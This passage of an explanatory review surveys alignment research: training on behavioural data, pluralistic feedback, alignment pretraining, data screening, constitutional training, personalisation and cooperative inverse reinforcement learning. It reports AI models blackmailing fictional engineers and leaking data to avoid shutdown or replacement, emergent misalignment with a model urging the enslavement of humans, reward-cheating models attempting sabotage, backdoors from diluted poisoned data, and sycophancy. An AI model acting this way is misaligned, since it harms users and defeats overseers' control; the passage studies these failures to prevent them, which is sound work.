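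The two explanations call for different remedies: if the model gives too little weight to harm, developers need to change its motivations, but if it misjudges what is real, they need to improve its judgment about its own situation. The difference matters less for deciding whether the model is safe to use, because a model that wrongly concludes that its victims are imaginary can harm them whatever its values are. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

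## What different training data can correct

If a model's picture of people is wrong because of its training data, different data should help. Researchers have tried training models on records of what people did, on feedback from a wider range of people, and on pretraining text that describes AI systems differently, and each change corrected something. However, a small set of examples can also change a model's behaviour on subjects far from their own, and developers often can't tell from reading the examples which ones will do this.

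### Records of what people did

GPT-4o's predictions of choices between gambles made people look too rational, possibly because written accounts of decisions are tidier than the decisions. Training on actual decisions is a direct remedy. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) compiled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Each training example contains a description of a participant, the text they saw and a question, and the model learns to predict their answer. The usual penalty of −log p is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the proportions in which similar people answer. If 80 of 100 similar people would choose a plain coffin, the model does best by giving that answer a probability of 80 per cent.

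Kolluri and colleagues trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40, measuring the distance between the distributions of predicted and real answers. In the paper published in November 2025, the best model, Qwen2.5-14B, made predictions that were 36 per cent closer to people's answers than before training, and 15 per cent closer than GPT-4o's. A preprint gave 26 and 13 per cent for the same comparisons. The table shows the preprint's results for Qwen2.5-14B.

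| | Distance from people's answers | Accuracy on individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.203 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9 |
| Qwen before training | 0.205 | 72.9 |
| Qwen trained to predict answers | 0.151 | 69.5 |
| Qwen trained on pairs of answers | 0.181 | 74.0 |
| Real answers, resampled | 0.125 | – |

Before training, Qwen matched the spread of answers no better than a uniform guess. Training closed about two thirds of the gap between Qwen's distance from that spread and 0.125, the distance that chance alone produces.

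But accuracy on individual answers fell. If 80 per cent of clients choose a plain coffin, a model that always predicts "plain" is right 80 per cent of the time. A model that predicts "plain" 80 per cent of the time and "ornate" 20 per cent is right only 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent of the time, although it describes the clients as a group better. Training on pairs of answers, one that a participant gave and one that they didn't, improved accuracy slightly but did less to improve the spread of answers. Developers therefore have to decide whether to reproduce the range of answers in a group or predict each person's answer as accurately as possible.

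Records help most when they come from a similar experiment. Training Llama 3 8B on three quarters of the conditions in a set of experiments cut the distance for the remaining conditions by 71 per cent. When the researchers held out questions instead, the reduction was 49 per cent. A funeral director with data on three leaflets could therefore expect better predictions about a fourth leaflet than about a question she had never asked.

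SocSci210 covers only Americans and closed questions, so the gains may not carry over to other countries or to conversation. Li and Ji also showed that a model can match people's answers closely and still give a wrong estimate of how much a leaflet changes those answers. Other models trained on behaviour are uneven too. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from 160 experiments. It accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation in people's behaviour on some tasks and just under 10 per cent on others. Even perfect predictions would not show which values produced the behaviour, because the identifiability theorem applies to any record of what people do.

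### Feedback from more varied people

Training on feedback fits a model to a kind of average of the raters' judgments, so changing the raters should change the result. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany who rated answers to prompts about gender. Raters disagreed in about 85 per cent of cases. Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

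The researchers then trained copies of seven models on different groups' ratings. Copies trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than copies trained on men's. How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than taking a majority vote, which discards the minority's objections. But lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean that a model serves more people, because someone who saw nothing wrong with the original answers might not consider the new ones an improvement.

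A better test is to ask the people who gave the feedback. In November 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries rated 21 models' answers for a dataset called PRISM. Few public datasets record as much about their raters, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) points out, so researchers can rarely check whom the feedback represents. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the participants two years later to talk to four systems without knowing which was which:

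| | Share of first answers preferred | Rating compared with the unchanged model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 22.0% | – |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained on the same ratings, with a learned profile of each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Given a written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from the pooled ratings, and learning each person's own preferences added only about 1.5 points. This is encouraging for developers who want one model for everyone. The result does not show that variety among the raters caused the gain, because Kirk and colleagues did not include a model trained on the same amount of feedback from a narrower group.

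Some of the gain also came from faults that people reward. The models trained on PRISM wrote longer answers, and each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 57 per cent higher odds that a participant would choose it. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage, though the personalised model kept a significant one. Both models were also more sycophantic and more likely to present themselves as a friend, and participants rated answers with these traits more highly even after the researchers adjusted for length. Recruiting people from 52 countries didn't remove the preference for flattery, which people in many places seem to share.

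More varied raters also don't help if the answers they compare are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on the user's faith and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, raters' choices can't show that some of them would prefer a religious one. If a model writes a religious reply 4 per cent of the time, only about 15 per cent of sets of four replies will contain at least one (1 − 0.96⁴).

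Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and gave 21 models the same everyday prompts. When a model answered a prompt four times, at least one answer expressed traditional values in 15 per cent of cases on average, although a substantial share of people in every country preferred such answers. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60 per cent.

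To test the effect on training, the researchers had GPT-4o pick the answers that best expressed a particular value, such as tradition, and fine-tuned models on its choices. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers beat the versions without fine-tuning in about half of comparisons, so they expressed the value hardly more than before. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers from a single model won about 70 to 90 per cent. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied answers but not whether users are better off. Zhang and colleagues then used varied answers in Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. An earlier collection, from 2022, had 169,352 comparisons by only 115 people.

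Recruiting raters in every country is expensive, so Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, generated comparisons from existing surveys. They took 100 representative respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn each person's survey answers into realistic dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that did not. This produced about 500,000 comparisons. Training Llama 3.1 8B on one country's comparisons brought the model's answers closer to that country's profile in a separate study of culture, reducing the error by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India).

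Indian evaluators judged the trained model's answer more typical of their country's values than the original model's in 72 per cent of comparisons, and Japanese evaluators did so in 71 per cent. In Brazil the figure was 58 per cent, which was not significantly better than chance. These figures probably overstate the difference people would notice in everyday use, because the researchers chose the 36 prompts on which the models differed most. The evaluators also judged what was typical of their country, not what they wanted for themselves. The dataset reproduces whatever respondents said, including the views that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women, so someone still has to decide which of a country's values an assistant should express.

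### Changing the pretraining text

Developers can also change the data a model is trained on before anyone gives it feedback. They commonly remove harmful text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information from pretraining data. Filtering can keep a model from learning about a dangerous technical subject, but it is less clear that filtering improves a model's conduct. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, cite research in which including some toxic text in pretraining led to safer models, apparently because the models learned to represent what they should avoid.

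Tice and colleagues studied the effect of training on text about AI. Much of what people write about AI systems, from science fiction to safety research, describes them deceiving people or seizing power. A model that learns to predict such text may also learn to associate this behaviour with AI assistants, and then behave that way when it acts as one. To test this, the researchers pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary text, and another used text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other.

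The models then answered questions that offered a good and a bad course of action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote no documents for the second set.

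| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the added documents often show an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered data contained almost no examples of an AI system facing such a choice.

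Much of the benefit remained after post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Developers may not need to retrain a model from scratch. When the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of base training, the post-trained model chose the bad option 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when they added them throughout.

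After post-training, the model trained on stories of bad behaviour unexpectedly chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Models therefore do not always adopt the AI behaviour described in their training data. This may be because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to identify and suppress during post-training.

The models were small, the researchers trained only one of each kind, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. Adding good examples also lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The documents changed how the models predicted AI systems would behave, which is different from correcting what the models had learned about people.

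### Narrow examples with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The blog post *Emergent Misalignment* quotes a fine-tuned model's answer that AI should enslave humans. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found the same effect in other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

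The leading explanation is that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and narrow training can bring forward a bad one. A calculation with made-up numbers shows why a few examples could be enough. Suppose the model assigns 99 per cent probability to a helpful character, who leaves a security flaw in one program in 1,000, and 1 per cent to a malicious one, who does so in half of programs. After one flawed program, Bayes' rule puts the odds at about 5 to 1 in favour of the malicious character, and after two, at about 2,500 to 1. Training doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but it similarly strengthens whatever makes the examples more probable. A character who is malicious only when coding would explain the examples equally well, but the model would have to learn that character from scratch, whereas it has already learned a generally malicious one from fiction.

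Some of the evidence for this explanation comes from what the models wrote. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Owain Evans describes models that wrote about needing to adopt a "bad boy persona". He also describes a model that Anthropic trained to cheat on coding tasks, which later attempted sabotage when researchers used it on a real safety project.

Emergent misalignment can be slight and hard to measure. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), six training runs on insecure code produced misaligned answers between about 2 and 5 per cent of the time, compared with none from the original model. For four of the six, the margin of error included zero. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) reports that further training on good examples reduced misalignment to low levels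 in most cases, whether or not those examples resembled the ones that had caused it. Tice and colleagues found that the good examples they added to pretraining did not help prevent emergent misalignment.

### Why reading the data is not enough

Developers screen training data for harmful content, which works only if data that causes harm also looks harmful. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested this on datasets that taught models false facts in one of two styles, "instructed" and "immersive". Only the instructed style made models misaligned. Two automatic screens that could recognise harmful content flagged very few examples in either style. In the dataset they flagged most, which concerned Brexit, one screen flagged 2.25 per cent of the examples and the other 1.25 per cent.

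The two styles differed in wording, and a simple program that counted words could distinguish them 89.3 per cent of the time. But a developer could not have told from those counts which style was dangerous, and would have had to train a model on each to find out.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

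An alternative is to examine what an example does to the model instead of what it says. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares the change in weights that each example would cause with the change that would make unsafe behaviour more likely. For a small training step,

change in log-probability of an unsafe answer ≈ step size × (g₁ · g₂),

where g₁ and g₂ are the directions in which the weights would move to make the training example and the unsafe answer more probable. If the inner product is positive, training on the example also makes the unsafe answer more likely, even if the two texts have nothing obvious in common. Examples that looked harmless but weakened safety included failed attempts to use software tools and answers that were simply very direct. The method requires developers to have examples of the unsafe behaviour, so it may miss kinds they haven't thought of.

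*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses language models to predict how training on a dataset will change a model's behaviour. A model that filters out bad examples was more accurate when given these forecasts. On UltraChat, a collection of conversations that already passes OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data, training on data filtered this way added the least misalignment in three of four models and tied with ordinary filtering in the fourth.

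An example's effect can depend on the rest of the training data, so no score for a single example can be right in every dataset. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that in small models, examples with little effect on their own can create a hidden backdoor when mixed with clean ones. A developer who checks two datasets separately could approve both and still get a misaligned model from the combination.

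### Whether good data would be enough

Some researchers see the remaining problems largely as a shortage of the right data. Zhang and colleagues argue that models already know about diverse values, and that training failed to bring them out because the answers it offered were too similar. Tice and colleagues call for open datasets aimed at catastrophic misalignment. No dataset can cover every situation, but one might not have to if narrow training on good behaviour generalises broadly. Evans thinks it may, as a counterpart to emergent misalignment, according to Qureshi's summary of the interview with him.

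*PLURAL* gives reason to doubt that supplying the data is enough. A simple classifier could identify which of five countries a respondent came from with 78 per cent accuracy using the paper's generated comparisons, so the comparisons contained a great deal of information about national differences. Yet the models trained on them kept only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' real profiles. When Agarwal and colleagues used the same data to train models to imitate the preferred replies instead of comparing pairs, the figure rose to 30 per cent, so the difference came from the training method.

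More data of the same kind would not correct other errors, such as the flattery that PRISM's participants rewarded. Correcting that error requires a different kind of evidence, such as whether people still value advice a month after receiving it.

Much therefore depends on how well good examples generalise, and the evidence so far is mixed. Training on Tice and colleagues' documents improved models' choices in situations the documents didn't describe, but it didn't protect the models from later training on harmful examples. According to Qureshi's summary, Evans considers today's alignment impressive but nowhere near reliable enough for more capable systems trusted with much higher stakes. Good behaviour in most situations may be enough for an assistant that drafts a daughter's plan for a funeral, because she can read it before anyone acts on it.

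## What different training methods can correct

Models can learn different values from the same examples, depending on their earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Developers who can't get better examples may therefore still be able to change what a model learns from the ones they have.

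### Written principles

Constitutional training uses written principles in place of some human judgments. It began with *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started from a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and trained it in four steps:

1. Critique and revision. The model answers a request meant to provoke harm, criticises its answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. In one example, it first recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then notes that this invades the neighbour's privacy, then advises against it. The cycle repeats with other principles.
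2. Imitation. A pretrained model learns to produce the final revised answers.
3. Comparison. The new model writes pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a language model judges which answer in each pair fits a principle better.
4. Reinforcement learning. A reward model learns from these judgments about harm, mixed with people's judgments about helpfulness, and the system trains against it.

The constitution contained about ten principles, whereas RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on people's labels of harm. Part of the improvement came from removing an error introduced by raters in the team's earlier work, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The earlier assistant learned to dodge such requests, while the new one explained its objections. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method,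 because the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

Constitutional training still depends on a learned picture of human values, because the judging model interprets words like "harmful" and "unethical" using what it learned in earlier training. Its judgements then train a reward model, which optimisation can exploit like any other. The main gain is that people can read and dispute ten principles, whereas nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels.

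Anthropic's constitutions have since moved from listing rules towards explaining reasons. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the 2023 version consisted of short, precise rules for choosing between responses, drawn from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The January 2026 version leaves more to judgment and, by Anthropic's description, explains in detail the values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic hopes that a model that has learned why a rule exists will behave sensibly in cases the rule does not cover.

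Li and colleagues tested this hope with three constitutions that contained the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the explained version. Models trained on each constitution then played a company's email agent that learns it may be replaced. The agent could try to prevent this through harmful actions, such as leaking confidential data. Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful actions, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify harm. In one Qwen model, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with explanations and 12 per cent with subrules. In another, it fell from 6 per cent to 0 with explanations and 2 per cent with subrules.

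In the main experiment, training on documents about a constitution and then on example conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Training on example conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48 and 14 per cent. With much more fine-tuning data, however, this second method did as well as the first in Qwen3-32B, so the main benefit of the documents may be to reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed.

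Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own models, some of which had blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists a similar temptation. The average rate of misaligned behaviour in three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

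In the most efficient dataset, which was less like the tests, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on it lowered the rate to about 1 per cent, matching the result from a set of temptation transcripts 28 times as large. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, the rate was 19 per cent.

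In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI characters reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In a related test, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But this kind of training taught models a character's values without fully getting them to answer as that character. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

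Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests improved the scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader audit. They add that none of these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

Anthropic also measures how well its released models follow the constitution. *Constitutional Adherence* summarises the procedure, in which an investigator model builds scenarios around 40 areas where the constitution differs from what a generically well-behaved model would do. Each transcript is scored from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scores particularly high. Claude Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor, although Anthropic found that it gave slightly more discouraging or moralising replies. Sonnet 5 also wrote much more often than earlier models that it might be in a test, which makes its scores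 weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic writes the standard, runs the test and publishes the result, so an independent measurement would be stronger evidence. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals.

### Fitting answers to one person's values

Training with a constitution, or with a reward model that pools everyone's comparisons, gives every user the same assistant. Another approach is to describe a user's values to the system and have it answer accordingly. In RLHF, this requires a reward model that can score the same answer differently for different people.

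To test whether reward models can do this, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, created 288 user profiles by combining 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey with 16 sets of style preferences, such as length and warmth. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to questions that people had asked chatbots. Two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges then had to pick the answer that suited a profile.

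With only the relevant value and style preferences in the prompt, the best models chose the correct answer more than 99 per cent of the time. With the full profile, which contained about 200 statements about values, they were right less than 75 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. The first figure is high partly because the researchers kept only the questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly with the relevant information. The drop still shows that the models could judge these answers but often failed to find the relevant part of the profile. When values favoured one answer and style the other, the models tended to follow style, so a religious client who likes short replies might get a short secular one.

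Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, added a step that selects the relevant values first:

1. The user completes a 57-item questionnaire, which gives each of 19 values a score above or below that user's own average.
2. A language model rates the relevance of each value to the user's question as 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. The system multiplies each value's importance by its relevance and selects the two values with the highest products.
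4. A prompt tells the model to favour those two values, and to give less weight to relevant values that the user considers unimportant.

Suppose the grieving daughter asks whether to follow her aunts' wishes about the service, and some of her scores are as follows.

| | Importance to her | Relevance to the question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Security | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
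| Tradition | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Self-direction | −0.4 | 1 | −0.40 |

The system would favour tradition and benevolence and play down self-direction. Without the relevance step, it would have picked benevolence and security, even though security has nothing to do with her question.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the profiles of 152 real people and a set of invented dilemmas. Language models rated which values each answer expressed and how logical it was. The table shows the rank correlation between the values in the answers and the user's own ranking of values.

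| Information or method | Match with the user's values | Logic (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | .13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | .13 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | .29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | .37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values, plus steering of activations | .48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values, plus fine-tuning for each value | .52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details hardly helped, which counts against using them to infer someone's values. Selecting values worked better than supplying the whole profile, as Ghate and colleagues' results would suggest.

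People noticed only a small effect. When 51 participants rated answers on a six-point scale, the selected values scored 4.62 with the targeted prompt and 4.44 without it. Participants did not rate value expression for the two stronger methods, so the evidence that those methods express a user's values better comes from a language model. Participants also judged which values an answer expressed, not whether the advice was good for them. These judgments can differ. In the two-year follow-up to PRISM, people liked a model's answers less when the model had a written description of the user.

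Under every form of personalisation, the match was generally lowest for users who cared most about power, status or achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. They also warn that answers matched to someone's values are likely to be more persuasive. For example, a funeral company that knew how much the daughter cared about tradition could use that knowledge to sell her an expensive coffin.

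### Correcting one value at a time

Sometimes a developer wants to change one value in a model without changing the others. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed 106 models and compared the models' values with people's, propose using the effective method that takes the fewest resources. The options, from least to most resource-intensive, are a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning and further pretraining. For each value, they estimate how far each method would move the model's score, and they count a method as effective if the shift exceeds a threshold based on typical differences between countries.

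They checked 20 prescriptions, for ten values in each of two small models, against results on a second dataset.

| Prescribed method | Prescriptions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 12 | 12 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 | 1 |
| Further pretraining | 1 | 1 |

The diagnosis identified the least demanding effective method in 14 of 20 cases, whereas always prescribing a prompt would have been right in 17. In one demonstration, a prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for power from 0.44 to the target of 0.85, although the diagnosis had prescribed fine-tuning. Tradition was the only value that prompts failed to move far enough in both models. The study supports trying a prompt first, at least for changing questionnaire answers, but gives little support for the diagnostic procedure.

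Step-by-step reasoning also changes values that developers didn't intend to change. Across the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, it raised scores for nearly all ten values, most of all hedonism and achievement, and slightly lowered the score for power. A developer who turns on reasoning to improve a model's answers to mathematics problems may therefore also change its answers about values.

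Fine-tuning has larger side effects. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) measured them for 15 values in eight open models in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*. They took four existing preference datasets, had a language model label the values in each answer, and kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the target value. They marked that answer as preferred, reversing the original verdict where necessary. They then trained the models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation and added a prompt that named the value.

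Training for one value also strengthened related ones. Training for justice produced more talk of fairness, and training for creativity produced more talk of innovation. Models refused more harmful requests after training for empathy, honesty or legality. Training for creativity made them refuse fewer, and lowered refusals even more than training for deception or violence did. But the training for deception and violence barely worked, which makes that comparison less alarming. It used fewer than 2,000 pairs for each value, against about 31,000 for creativity, and the models expressed either value in fewer than 10 per cent of their answers.

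Training on each of the 15 values made the models express more empathy and validate users more. Training on values in general might cause this, but empathy is also one of the most common values in the original collections, so training on almost any part of them might have taught it. Comparing the trained models with the original models can't distinguish between these explanations. Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the change in tone.

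### Keeping the system uncertain about what people want

Each of these methods fixes a target before training the system to reach it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, instead leaves the system uncertain about the target. A person and an AI system play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The system starts with a probability for each of several possible reward functions and updates these probabilities as it observes the person. Because they share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the system and the system has a reason to ask questions, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if alone.

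Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the daughter would value a cremation at 10, and a 40 per cent chance that she would value it at −20. Booking one without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If asking reduces the value by 1 and she would say no to a cremation she didn't want, asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Once the assistant is 99 per cent sure that she wants a cremation, the expected value is 9.7 for booking immediately and 8.9 for asking. The same reasoning can lead an uncertain system to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it is about to do something they don't want.

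This safeguard depends on the true reward function being among those the system considers. Suppose the assistant assumes that the daughter cares mostly about either cost or ceremony, when she actually wants whatever her father asked for. She makes ten choices, each with a probability of 0.2 if she cared about cost and 0.1 if she cared about ceremony. If the two possibilities started out equally likely, the odds in favour of cost are now 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The assistant is 99.9 per cent sure of something false and no longer has a reason to ask. Updating by Bayes' rule can't correct this, because an explanation that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. In 2018 Ryan Carey constructed examples in which errors of this kind remove a system's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

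Even the favoured explanation in the example gave her ten choices a probability of only one in ten million, which is a warning sign. A developer could reserve some probability for "none of the above" and have the system stop and ask whenever its best explanation fits this badly. This would catch some errors, but not a wrong explanation that fits well. Armstrong and Mindermann's cake example showed that opposite values can predict exactly the same choices.

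### Whether values can be maximised at all

Designers who make an AI system uncertain about the reward function still assume that there is one to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects this assumption. In a 2025 talk, summarised by Cheng in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she argued that AI design rests on two mistakes about human values.

The first mistake, according to Chang, is to suppose that a measurable proxy can track a value across a wide range of circumstances. She thinks no proxy described without reference to values can do this, however much data supports it. Her example is a hiring algorithm that favours applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff, and so marks down good candidates who differ from them. Many engineers would accept the example but still look for a better proxy.

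The second is to suppose that one option must be better than another, worse, or exactly as good. Chang thinks that in hard choices the options can instead be "on a par". Suppose the daughter can't decide between burial and cremation, and the funeral director then takes £20 off the price of the burial. If she had valued the two exactly equally, the discount should lead her to choose burial, but it probably wouldn't. A reward model gives each plan a single number, so it can represent the two as equal but not as on a par. If their scores were equal, the £20 discount would be enough to give burial the higher score.

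Chang argues that people resolve hard choices by committing to an option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. A system might predict which option the daughter would commit to, but its prediction wouldn't commit her to it. If the system acted on the prediction, its values would differ from hers.

Ahmed and colleagues object to maximising for a different reason. Their review of alignment papers, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, concludes that researchers often reduce alignment to maximising utility, which separates values from the circumstances in which people hold them. They also worry that replacing human annotators with synthetic data and AI judges could remove ways for people to contest the values a model learns. This worry applies directly to constitutional training, which lets people dispute the principles but leaves the individual verdicts to a model.

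In practice, an assistant has to give some answer, and training it requires some signal. A developer can use a score to rank a cruel funeral plan below a kind one without believing that the score measures everything good about a funeral. Limits on optimisation help keep the system away from answers where the score means little. When two plans have similar scores, the assistant can describe both and let the daughter choose. This is close to Chang's own proposal to bring people into hard choices and build smaller systems that each specialise in one kind of normative problem.

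This reply answers the objection that a score can't capture all of human values, because it doesn't depend on the score doing so. But it doesn't solve the problem of recognising hard choices. Two options may get similar scores because the choice between them is hard, or only because it hardly matters. A choice can also be hard when the scores differ widely. If 75 of 100 raters prefer the cremation plan, the reward model will score it clearly higher, and the assistant may recommend it without asking the one person for whom the choice is hard.
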